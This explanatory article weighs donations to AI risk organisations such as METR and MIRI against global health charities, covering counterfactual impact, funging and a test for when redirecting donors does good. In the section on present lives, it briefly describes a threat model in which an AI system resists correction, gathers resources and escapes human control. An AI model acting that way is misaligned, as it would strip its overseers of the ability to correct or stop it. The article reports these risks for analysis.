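# Donations to AI risk organisations and to global health charities: what each achieves and whether money moves between them

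## What it means for a donation to make a difference

AI risk organisations are nonprofits whose main aim is to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Global health charities deliver health programmes, such as malaria prevention and childhood vaccination, in poor countries. Both raise money from private donors, some of whom give to both. Some critics urge donors to stop funding AI risk organisations because they think the money would save more lives in global health. Whether following that advice does any good depends on where the money goes instead, and on how much good one more dollar does in each place it might go.

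### What the money pays for

The Against Malaria Foundation buys insecticide-treated bed nets and helps pay to distribute them. The netting keeps mosquitoes off a sleeping child, and the insecticide kills or repels them. A net costs about $2, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving supports AMF with significant gift*. In May 2026 GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, approved a $276 million grant to the foundation to pay for 92 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and part of the cost of distributing them between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell estimates in *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) that the grant will avert about 67,000 deaths. Surveyors will visit households to check whether the nets arrived, whether people hung them up and whether the nets stay usable.

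METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an AI risk organisation that spends its money on research. Its staff study the most advanced AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves, to learn whether developers are on track to lose control of them. They publish their findings for governments, companies and the public. METR's *Why donate?* lists work that includes measuring how long a task AI agents can complete and a pilot assessment, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risk from misaligned agents operating inside those companies. METR accepts free use of models from AI companies but no money, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones.

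Most steps between a dollar given to a global health charity and a protected child can be checked. METR does good by influencing other people's decisions, such as a developer's decision to hold back a model or a government's decision to write a rule. Its effect is harder to check because nobody can observe the catastrophes that didn't happen.

### How the two causes came to share donors

Two hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell states its results as multiples of a fixed benchmark, originally based on the value of giving cash to poor people, so "6x" means six times as much good per dollar as the benchmark. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grantmaker that grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna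 and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, but Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld on Coefficient Giving's (GiveWell, 2017). By 2025 it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and it has funded AI safety since 2015. Forbes India reported that the largest share of the couple's giving has gone to global health. Coefficient Giving also supplied $212 million of the $276 million for the Congolese nets (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

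Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to benefit others as much as possible, joined the two causes. Much of its early work concerned global poverty. Members of Giving What We Can, one of its first organisations, pledged at least a tenth of their income to whatever would best "fight poverty in developing countries". Around the end of 2014 the pledge changed to improving "the lives of others". The change was controversial, and jefftk (2023) recalls in *GWWC Pledge History* that some people feared it would dilute what the group stood for. Work on AI risk had meanwhile grown up in a separate and much smaller circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which a few private donors supported. Campos and Schiff describe in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* how effective altruism came to dominate that circle during the 2010s.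 Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, which became the field's main grantmaker and had given it $330 million by 2023. The University of Oxford (2022) noted that some Giving What We Can members now concentrate on charities that guard against existential risks.

A person who gives to METR may well have heard of bed net charities, and may have given to them too. That makes it easier to imagine the donor switching causes, but it also means the donor may already have compared the two and chosen.

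### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual impact of a donation is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, who receives a grant for a line of research that ten other teams are also pursuing. If those teams would have found her results anyway, the grant achieved much less than her published work suggests.

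Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, when it was still a nonprofit. Critics hold that the money helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so raised the risk. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, perhaps by raising funds a little earlier, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety. The two sides can agree on everything OpenAI did afterwards and still disagree about the grant, because they disagree about what would have happened without it.

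A gift can also change what other funders do. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives a hypothetical example in which a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which causes a government to spend another $5,000 on distributing them. Together they save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250, so the charity's $5,000 accounts for 750 lives, at a little under $7 each. The method GiveWell used in 2011 would divide the combined $10,000 by the 1,000 lives, giving $10 per life.

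Drawing in other people's money like this is called leverage. The reverse is funging, where one funder gives less to a project because another has given more, so the donor who gave more in effect pays for something else. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) uses the example of a wedding list. Once great-aunt Sally has bought the toaster, another guest who had meant to buy it can spend the money on a different present.

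Funging can be large. GiveWell put the chance that one of two big malaria funders would step in to fund a programme of preventive malaria medicine at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. This difference is one important reason it rated the programme at about 30 times the value of cash in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo. GiveWell gave the displaced money some value, but it rated those funders' alternative spending as only about 14% as valuable as the medicine programme. GiveWell staff concede that the probabilities are subjective guesses.

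Researchers can occasionally check such a guess. GiveWell's *Would other organizations have funded AMF’s bednet distributions if AMF hadn’t?* examines five distributions from 2012 and 2013 that the Against Malaria Foundation considered but did not fund. In one case, another funder committed money soon afterwards. In two cases the nets came six to nine months later than they would have, and in the other two the delays were 18 months and about three years. GiveWell took this as a sign that the foundation was not mainly displacing other money. But five cases is a small sample, and whatever deterred the foundation may also have deterred other funders. If so, a typical distribution would find another funder more easily than these did.

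The Congolese grant has the same problem on a far larger scale. It buys 92 million nets, but GiveWell estimates that it adds only about 46 million to the number distributed. Without the grant, the Global Fund, the main international funder of malaria control, would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets in the country. It will now probably spend the same sum on delivery alone. Each additional net costs about $6, including delivery.

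### The next dollar

Average cost-effectiveness is all the good a charity has done divided by all it has spent. Marginal cost-effectiveness is the good done by the next dollar. Suppose a charity has vaccinated every child in a town for $10 each, and the children still unvaccinated live in hill villages where each one costs $50 to vaccinate. A donor who relies on the average will expect the next $50 to vaccinate five children, but it will vaccinate one.

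The net grant is an example of this gap. GiveWell rated it at about 16x overall. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains that greater confidence in the evidence led GiveWell to make a larger grant, which included provinces closer to its funding threshold. That threshold was then 6x. An extra dollar given to such a programme therefore does less than the overall rating implies.

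A charity has room for more funding if it can still put extra money to good use. GiveWell judges this by what an additional donation results in, which may differ from what the charity officially spends it on. GiveWell argued that Smile Train, a surgery charity, had enough money but too few surgeons, so more donations could not simply buy more operations. Earmarking a gift does not solve this problem, because the charity can move its unrestricted money out of the programme the donor chose.

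Budolfson and Spears calculate the good done per dollar donated by multiplying three factors: the good done per unit of a charity's activity, the activity added per dollar of budget, and the growth in the budget per dollar given. If any factor is zero, so is the product. Suppose a wealthy backer tops up an excellent charity's budget to the same total each year. The last factor would then be zero for a small donor, whose gift would only save the backer money.

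All this is easiest to apply when benefits rise smoothly with spending, but Côté and Steuwer (2022) point out in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that they often do not. They imagine a farmer with a rock in her field that takes two people to lift. One worker alone achieves nothing, so a farmer who judged the value of hiring by the first worker would never clear the field. Côté and Steuwer accept that bed nets avoid this problem, but they think efforts to change institutions or customs do not. Much AI policy work looks more like lifting the rock. The value of a marginal dollar there has to be an expected value, so a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about an outcome worth a million units of good counts as one unit.

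The comparison also needs a common unit. In health it is usually the healthy life-year, one year of life in full health. Curing a condition that would have taken away a fifth of someone's health for ten years gains two healthy life-years. Economists use two closely related measures, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) and the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). YHEC's *Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs)* (2016) defines a DALY as one healthy year lost, while a QALY is one gained. Grantmakers use the unit routinely. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving set its bar for health grants at one healthy year for every $100, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Measuring an AI risk organisation's work in the same unit requires guessing how much it lowers the probability of a catastrophe and how many years of life the catastrophe would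 take.

### The redirection test

Counterfactual reasoning applies to a critic who talks a donor out of a gift as much as to the donor, because the critic is trying to change where somebody else's money goes. abrahamrowe (2025), in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, argues that anyone who influences another person's giving deserves credit only for the improvement over what that person would otherwise have funded. Moving $1 million from a project that yields 95 units of good per dollar to one that yields 105 adds 10 million units. Moving the same sum from a useless project to one that yields 10 units per dollar adds just as much, although the second donor still ends up funding a far worse project than either of the first donor's.

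In that example all the money arrives at the better project. Discouragement offers no such guarantee. Take a donor who was about to give $1 to an AI risk organisation and now does not. Let A be the good that this marginal dollar would have done. A share r of it, the redirected share, goes to a global health charity, where a marginal dollar does G units of good. Another share, o, goes to other charities, where it does O units. The donor keeps the rest, which counts as zero. (Money that the donor puts aside and gives away later belongs in r or o.) The world gains r × G + o × O and loses A, so the discouragement does good only if

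**r × G + o × O > A**

All three values have to be counterfactual. For instance, if a large funder steps in to replace the lost dollar, A is the value of whatever that funder would otherwise have supported, not the value of the AI organisation's work.

In an invented case, a marginal dollar does 10 units of good in global health, 5 at the AI organisation and a negligible amount at other charities. A critic persuades a donor to drop a planned $1,000 gift to the AI organisation, which loses 5,000 units. If $600 of that money goes to global health instead, it does 6,000 units of good, a net gain of 1,000. If only $300 does, it brings 3,000 units, and the world is 2,000 units worse off, even though the critic was right that global health is twice as good a cause. The break-even point is $500. In general, when O is zero, the critic does good only if r is greater than A divided by G, which is one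 half in this case.

If the donor gives away the whole $1,000, and whatever doesn't go to global health goes to other charities that do 1 unit per dollar, the share that must reach global health falls from 50% to about 44%.

At either end of A's range, the size of the redirected share no longer decides whether withholding a donation from the AI organisation does good. If A is greater than G, and the other charities do no more good per dollar than global health does, then even a donor who redirects every cent does less good than the original donation would have done, and no value of r is enough. A critic who ranks the causes wrongly therefore cannot make up for the error by persuading donors to redirect more. If A is zero, because the AI organisation has no use for the money or its work changes nothing, any share that reaches global health is a gain, however small. And if A is negative, as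 the critics of the OpenAI grant believe it was in that case, the donor does good even by keeping the money.

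## The case for steering donors from AI risk to global health

The case usually starts with how much good a modest sum can do for poor people. The philosopher Peter Singer compared people in rich countries to a bystander who could save a drowning child at little cost. As Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) recounts, nobody would excuse a bystander who let the child die to protect an expensive watch. GiveWell estimates that $5,000 given to the Malaria Consortium, which runs prevention programmes, could save a life.

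Jeff Kaufman compared global poverty work with AI risk work in a 2015 conference talk, *Why Global Poverty?* At the time, Britain's health service would pay up to about $50,000 for a year of healthy life, while GiveWell's rough estimate for deworming tablets was $75. Kaufman's main worry about AI risk work was that nobody could tell whether it was succeeding. A poverty charity can run trials or ask people what they need. AI safety researchers might prove theorems they thought would help and win the respect of mathematicians, but he warned that everything would "still seem like it's going well" even if they had picked the wrong theorems.

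That is an argument for ranking global health above AI risk. Critics often conflate it with the claims that AI risk work is worthless and that donors who stop funding it will buy bed nets instead. A critic can be right about how much good each cause does and still be wrong about where the donors' money will go. Under the redirection test, that mistake can make the advice to switch harmful if AI risk work does some good, even if less than bed nets, but not if the work is worthless.

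### Early objections to the Singularity Institute

For years, donors who wanted to reduce AI risk gave mainly to the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a post for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

Another critic proposed a better use for the money the same year, in a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of the institute's supporters wrote. *Transparency and Accountability* argued that the lack of openness at the institute (SIAI) "justifies giving to VillageReach over SIAI". VillageReach was then GiveWell's top-rated health charity. The post also suggested using a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable money for later grants, until a more transparent existential risk charity appeared. A defender replied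 that the critic had ignored the institute's public work, including its Singularity Summit conference and academic papers.

*Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) is the fullest critique, written after repeated requests for GiveWell to evaluate the institute. The institute's staff thought someone might build an AI far more intelligent than people, which would reshape the world to suit whatever goal its makers had given it. They therefore wanted to work out in advance how to specify a "Friendly" goal, one in harmony with what humans want.

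Karnofsky thought this plan dangerous even if the institute carried it out well. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument for the design's safety, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the institute switched the AI on. He argued that complex plans usually fail when their makers cannot learn from trying them, and that the institute would get only one real test of this plan.

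He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it displays the best route and lets the user decide whether to take it, whereas an agent works out the best action and carries it out. Almost all software could run as a tool, so Karnofsky expected that very advanced AI could too. People could then use it to study AI safety, which might make the institute's theory obsolete. More generally, he put the chance that the institute's idea of "Friendliness" would prove meaningless or irrelevant at over 90%. He concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that if it did have an effect, it would raise the risk.

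Karnofsky doubted the organisation as well as its theory. It had few impressive endorsements, and he suspected that its best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, disagreed with its views. It set itself no clear tests. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Its staff spent much of their time on activities that had little to do with AI. People at the institute told Karnofsky (2011) about a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet.

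He advised donors to withhold their money, partly because losing it would give the institute a reason to improve. If it did not improve, he hoped its supporters would leave, "freeing up resources for other approaches to doing good". But he considered existential risk a promising area for philanthropy, and he advised donors who cared about human extinction to set up a fund with "existential risk" in its name and wait for better organisations. He did not tell them to buy bed nets, and money in such a fund may end up at a different AI risk organisation.

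Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, replied in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that Karnofsky's objections were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken in ways that the institute had never clearly explained. Staff reported that three or four people now regularly checked the bank accounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, argued that the reforms had depended on donors' money, because the institute had needed continued funding to take a chance on Muehlhauser, who was turning it round. Another commenter answered that many of the reforms had cost very little.

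Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that building a tool would avoid the problem. He thought the mathematics was not much easier to get right for a tool than for an agent, though a tool might be somewhat safer. A systems administrator added that people routinely turn tools into agents by letting a program act with as little supervision as possible once it gives reliable answers. Developers have since done this with the AI agents that METR studies.

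The claim that MIRI's work was worthless persisted after these reforms. In 2014 a blogger called su3su2u1, a physicist working in machine learning, compared donating to MIRI to "spending money on personal entertainment" and counted only six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in the institute's history. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied in *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) that until about 2013 MIRI had mainly tried to draw attention to AI risk. By then Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and some leading AI researchers were discussing it, though Alexander admitted that crediting MIRI with this took some faith. su3su2u1 was unmoved and argued that a research institute should be judged by whether other researchers cite it.

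### Karnofsky's change of mind

Four years after his critique, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now saw AI risk differently. He gave his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had taken the experts' silence as a sign that they had strong arguments against the institute but weren't bothering to make them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks but had no concrete reasons to dismiss them.

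The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* then made much the same case as MIRI had, but more clearly. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but the prominent researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right goals was a problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the researchers he followed used his distinction between tools and agents. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and now thought that agents might be much easier to build than tools. MIRI had also become better run.

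By 2016 he was calling AI risk an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to Coefficient Giving.

Karnofsky's reversal is strong evidence against the objections he gave up, but weaker evidence about what the next donation would achieve. Much of his change of mind came from how experts received the argument, which bears on whether the risk is real but has little bearing on how far a grant reduces it. He wrote that the case was far from settled. He also acknowledged that his social circle had played a relatively minor part. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked on existential risk at Oxford.

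### Unproven causes

*Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)* (Wildeford, 2013) makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on a judgement of MIRI's competence. Wildeford accepted that the far future matters more than anything else, but denied that anyone knew how to improve it reliably. He therefore planned to return to giving to GiveWell's top charities, except where a donation elsewhere would teach him something about impact.

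Wildeford's evidence was a list of good ideas that had failed. The Even Start Family Literacy Program taught literacy skills and encouraged parents and children to read together, but had no effect. GiveWell had once estimated that VillageReach, the charity that the LessWrong critic preferred to the Singularity Institute in 2010, saved a life for under $1,000. After further investigation, GiveWell was not sure that the charity had achieved anything. Deworming was widely quoted as costing $3.41 per healthy life-year, until GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheets and the estimate rose to $326.43. Wildeford argued that if estimates of a charity's impact shrink this much where researchers have data, donors should expect them to shrink even more where there are none.

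He added that long chains of events are less likely than they seem. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 35%. Experts also predict poorly when they forecast human behaviour and get no feedback, as is the case with most forecasts about human extinction.

The failures are good evidence that untested estimates tend to be too high, but they cannot show how inflated an AI risk estimate is. Supporters of AI risk work told Wildeford that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and the work would still beat global health. He replied with the example of Moody's, a credit-rating agency that had raised its estimated risk of default on its safest securities by 50% as a precaution. Defaults turned out to be about 200 times more likely than the agencies had claimed. This is a reason to be less comfortable with a margin of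 1,000, though it does not show that the margin is too small. Health estimates can also move in either direction. The $75 for deworming that Kaufman quoted in 2015 was less than a quarter of Wildeford's corrected figure.

One reader objected at the time that insisting on provable short-term results could make donors too cautious, and that more lives could be lost later as a result. Wildeford took the concern seriously but thought people still knew too little to choose well among long-term projects. That position could change as knowledge improved, and his career suggests that it did, since by 2024 he was running an institute for AI policy. That year, a reader who had gone through his old posts couldn't find where he had changed his view, and asked him when and why he had.

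### The charge that AI risk took over

Dylan Matthews, a columnist at Vox, broadened the argument into a criticism of effective altruism as a whole after attending its conference in California in 2015. He wrote that the movement had begun by fighting global poverty and was turning to computer science research. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes his view that it had become obsessed with ideas that "reflect the class position and interests of the movement's members". Several people at the conference had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with the risk of extinction. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints passages in which he also objected that a tiny chance of saving vast numbers of future people could be used to justify almost anything.

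Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They wrote that people focused on AI were a minority and that organisations such as GiveWell and Giving What We Can still worked mainly on the developing world. They called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of the poor, and accepted that the movement could be self-congratulatory. Matthews remained interested in the movement. In *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* (2022), he agreed that things had "gotten weird" and described the movement as more powerful and more idiosyncratic than when he first encountered it in 2013.

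Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, later made a harsher accusation in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. She argued that the movement's founders had cared most about AI from the start, rather than drifting towards it, and had used poverty relief to attract donors and recruits. She drew on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman and old forum posts. In 2012 William MacAskill, one of the founders, wrote that for anyone who takes the arguments seriously, relieving poverty is "dwarfed by existential risk mitigation". A year later Yudkowsky called work on AI risk "the actual plot" and valued the movement's other causes only for the attention and people they brought in.

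These posts show that several influential people ranked AI risk first early on and some thought it wise to talk about poverty in public. The posts are weaker evidence of a plan to deceive. MacAskill wrote on an open forum, and in the same message he called saving a life in the developing world good. A 2019 guide advised the movement's organisers to mention a range of causes so that newcomers would not feel misled.

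Techdirt has mixed evidence on the separate question of whether the poor lost money. A 2017 survey of the movement described newcomers who started out supporting work on poverty and later warmed to work on AI. These people may well move their donations too. Jonas Vollmer, however, said that his fundraising group, Raising for Effective Giving, put long-term causes first but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities. To that extent, people who cared most about the far future were raising money for the poor.

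Kaufman had already answered the complaint about lost money in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015), five days after his case for global poverty. He still thought the advocates of AI risk work were wrong. But he told critics who warned people away from effective altruism that they were not helping, because most donors to AI risk would otherwise "spend their money on themselves". Some people had switched from Oxfam to MIRI, he wrote, but far more had joined the movement and begun giving much more to poverty charities.

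Kaufman was imagining donors who had never heard of effective altruism. If someone talks a donor who has already pledged a tenth of their income out of giving to MIRI, that donor has still promised to give the money away. Kaufman gave no figures for either kind of donor, and Karnofsky, Wildeford and Weiss-Blatt did not estimate how much of the money would reach a health charity either.

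## The case for funding AI risk organisations first

Many supporters of AI risk organisations think the critics are wrong to rank global health above AI risk. They have two separate arguments for putting AI risk first. One counts only people alive today, and the other also counts everyone who might live in the future.

### Counting only people alive today

The present-lives argument has three premises:

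1. Advanced AI could kill nearly everyone, and could do so within the lifetimes of people alive now.
2. Lowering the probability of that outcome is worth the number of lives at stake multiplied by the size of the reduction.
3. Donations to AI risk organisations lower the probability enough to save more lives per dollar, on average, than donations to global health.

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of extinction. With about eight billion people alive today, it saves 8,000 lives on average. Scott Alexander made this argument in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), using a figure of 7,000 lives, and estimated that GiveWell's charities would need $30 million to save as many. He thought the same sum could probably reduce the risk of extinction by much more than one microdoom. He also liked that the argument requires no unusual philosophy, only the belief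 that AI "might kill you and everyone you know".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. AI could help malicious people make biological or chemical weapons, or it could escape human control. Designers struggle to specify exactly what they want, and almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep itself running and gather resources. Such a system might therefore resist correction. If it also improved itself until it could outthink people, they might never regain control.

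Researchers have seen small versions of the early steps. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe an experiment in which researchers trained a program to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the right, because it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. Nobody has observed the later steps, and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative. Nick Bostrom responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that a probability can be hard to measure without being small. A traveller who cannot tell whether a cave holds a hungry lion should not treat it as safe. That is a good reason for caution, but a donor cannot use it to estimate how large the risk is.

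Other critics complain that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation. Part of this complaint is that such talk drives investment in AI, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence of this and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. The complaint matters little to a donor choosing between METR and bed nets, because funding bed nets wouldn't reduce misinformation either.

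Counting only present people can also favour building powerful AI quickly. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might cure ageing and raise that to about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then lengthen the average life unless the chance of its killing everyone exceeded 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. If safety improves with time, the best delay in Bostrom's model is usually less than ten years. This weakens the case for funding campaigns for a long pause but strengthens the case for funding safety research, because the longer people could live after a safe launch, the more they gain from each reduction in the risk. William MacAskill had earlier warned, in a reply to Alexander's post, that people who cared about AI only for the sake of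 the present generation might decide that its benefits outweighed the danger and try to speed it up.

The premise about donations is the weakest of the three. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) contains rough estimates of $375 per present life saved through AI risk work and $4,500 through global health. It nevertheless treats the two as about equal, since such estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The author also found it suspicious that AI risk work should come out on top whether or not one cares about future people. A commenter on the post argued that the first billion dollars probably achieves far more than later billions, so the next dollar could do less good than one spent on bed nets. The commenter still thought that reducing extinction risk came first for anyone who gave moderate weight to future generations. That supports funding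 AI risk work first, but it depends on valuing future people as well as present ones.

Shulman and Thornley ask the easier question of how much the American government should spend on preventing such catastrophes. Using published estimates, they put the chance that AI, nuclear war or an engineered pandemic kills at least five billion people this century at about 17%. This gives an American roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a programme costing less than $400 billion, with up to $10 billion for AI, and assume it would lower the risk of such a catastrophe over the decade by at least a tenth of a percentage point. Even at $7 million per American life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, they estimate the benefit at $646 billion.

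GiveWell's charities are much harder to beat, because they save a life for about $5,000. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $80,000 per life saved, counting people in every country, or $16,000 if it lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which they think is more realistic. *From an altruistic cause prioritization perspective, existential risk seems to require longtermism* agrees that work on existential risk can beat other public spending through its benefits to people alive now, but argues that it beats global health only if the value of future generations is counted too.

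### Counting future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because extinction would also cut off the rest of human history, which could last far longer than the few thousand years of civilisation so far. He believed most people hold the opposite view.

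Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), builds on this comparison. Applied to donations, his argument runs:

1. A good life adds value, and it adds as much in the distant future as it does now.
2. The future could contain an enormous number of such lives.
3. Extinction would prevent all of them.
4. Donations to AI risk organisations make extinction less likely.

Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives for about a century, that makes 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives. A microdoom, which saves 8,000 present lives on average, is worth ten billion future ones. Bostrom considers the 10<sup>16</sup> figure conservative because it leaves out people living in space and minds running on computers.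 He suggests, though only as a rule of thumb, that anyone acting out of concern for humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

Many people deny that it is a loss if future people never exist, and others distrust any argument that multiplies a vast number by a tiny probability. Shulman and Thornley object that the argument "overshoots", because a government that followed it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, so that they could restart civilisation after a disaster. Voters would reject such policies. The objection applies less to donors, who spend their own money and don't need voters' approval. Supporters can also make a more modest claim. MacAskill prefers to promote the view that people should do much more for future generations,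 which leaves room for other priorities.

The figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives also assumes that humanity escapes every other danger for a billion years. If the risk of extinction were one in 10,000 every year, humanity could expect to last 10,000 years. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, think that natural hazards alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years. Nuclear and biological weapons might shorten that by a factor of ten or a hundred. With a billion people alive at a time, 10,000 years would hold about 100 billion lives, which is a tiny fraction of Bostrom's total but 12 times the number of people alive today. The commenter who asked for moderate weight on future generations guessed that valuing them at 10 to 100 times the present one would put extinction risk first.

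A donor who accepts all this still needs a reason to choose AI, because Bostrom also named biotechnology and nanotechnology as possible sources of catastrophe. Supporters choose AI because they think it poses the largest risk. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at about one in ten.

### Little money and little time

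Supporters add that AI risk work is neglected. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while companies spent billions on making AI more capable. In 2022 only about 400 people worked on alignment, the effort to give AI goals compatible with human welfare. The field has grown since then, but so has the AI industry. When a problem attracts little money, some of the best projects may still lack funding, so an extra dollar can achieve a lot.

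A donation can also achieve little if the field is short of good projects. In the discussion under *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Alexander himself mentioned that charities focused on the long term were having trouble finding new things to fund. The post's author doubted that AI safety offered any easy early gains, and was unsure whether past efforts had done more good than harm, apart from those that brought people into the field. So the gap between safety and industry spending gives donors a reason to look for good projects, but they may have trouble finding one.

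Early work may matter more than later work because it shapes what follows. Growiec and Prettner describe the industry's main plan as using each generation of AI to help train a slightly more capable one. If developers work that way, both sound methods and mistakes could carry over from one generation to the next. People also could not correct an AI's goals once it had taken control. The usual objection is that early researchers may study the wrong kind of system, a concern Karnofsky had about the Singularity Institute in 2012. This objection applies less to METR, which studies the most advanced existing agents.

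The danger may also be close. In 2022 Alexander quoted a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. Such AI could change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. By April 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was 2032, according to Growiec and Prettner. They also report that in March 2026 forecasters there put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about three percentage points. The true figure may be higher, because forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

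The present-lives argument is stronger if a catastrophe would come soon. One reader of *Prioritizing x-risks* objected that many people alive today will be old or dead by the time a catastrophe comes, so preventing it would save fewer years of their lives. This objection matters much less if the catastrophe comes in the 2030s than in the 2090s.

These forecasts are opinions about the size of the danger, which is a poor guide to the value of a donation. Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance of catastrophe above 95%. If he is right, a grant may barely change the outcome. A donor could do more good in a world where the danger is 10% and a few well-placed researchers could halve it. A near danger also limits what donations can achieve, because a research programme that takes ten years to produce results would finish too late. If progress in AI slows, MacAskill expects people who joined because the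 danger seemed close to leave for other work.

### What safety would be worth

Growiec and Prettner ask how much a planner who wanted the best for humanity would pay to remove the danger. They break the path to catastrophe into four probabilities. Transformative AI arrives with probability p<sub>1</sub> and takes over society's main decisions with probability p<sub>2</sub>. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p<sub>3</sub>. If they do not, they may still go wrong later without the AI correcting them, with probability p<sub>4</sub>. The chance of doom is then

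**p(doom) = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × (1 − p<sub>3</sub>) × p<sub>4</sub>**

If all four are one half, it comes to about 19%.

The planner adds up human welfare over time, gives later years less weight, and counts nothing after extinction. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and might grow by 30% after one that goes well. How much extinction risk the planner would accept for that faster growth depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Under Growiec and Prettner's preferred assumption, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If extra consumption keeps more of its value, the planner accepts up to 45%.

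Growiec and Prettner use this more risk-tolerant planner to estimate how much safety is worth, so that their estimate errs on the low side. They assume a 1% chance that AI kills everyone as soon as it takes over and, if it does not, a 1% chance that it does so 50 years later. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year forever to remove both risks. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year, the figure is 25%. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety.

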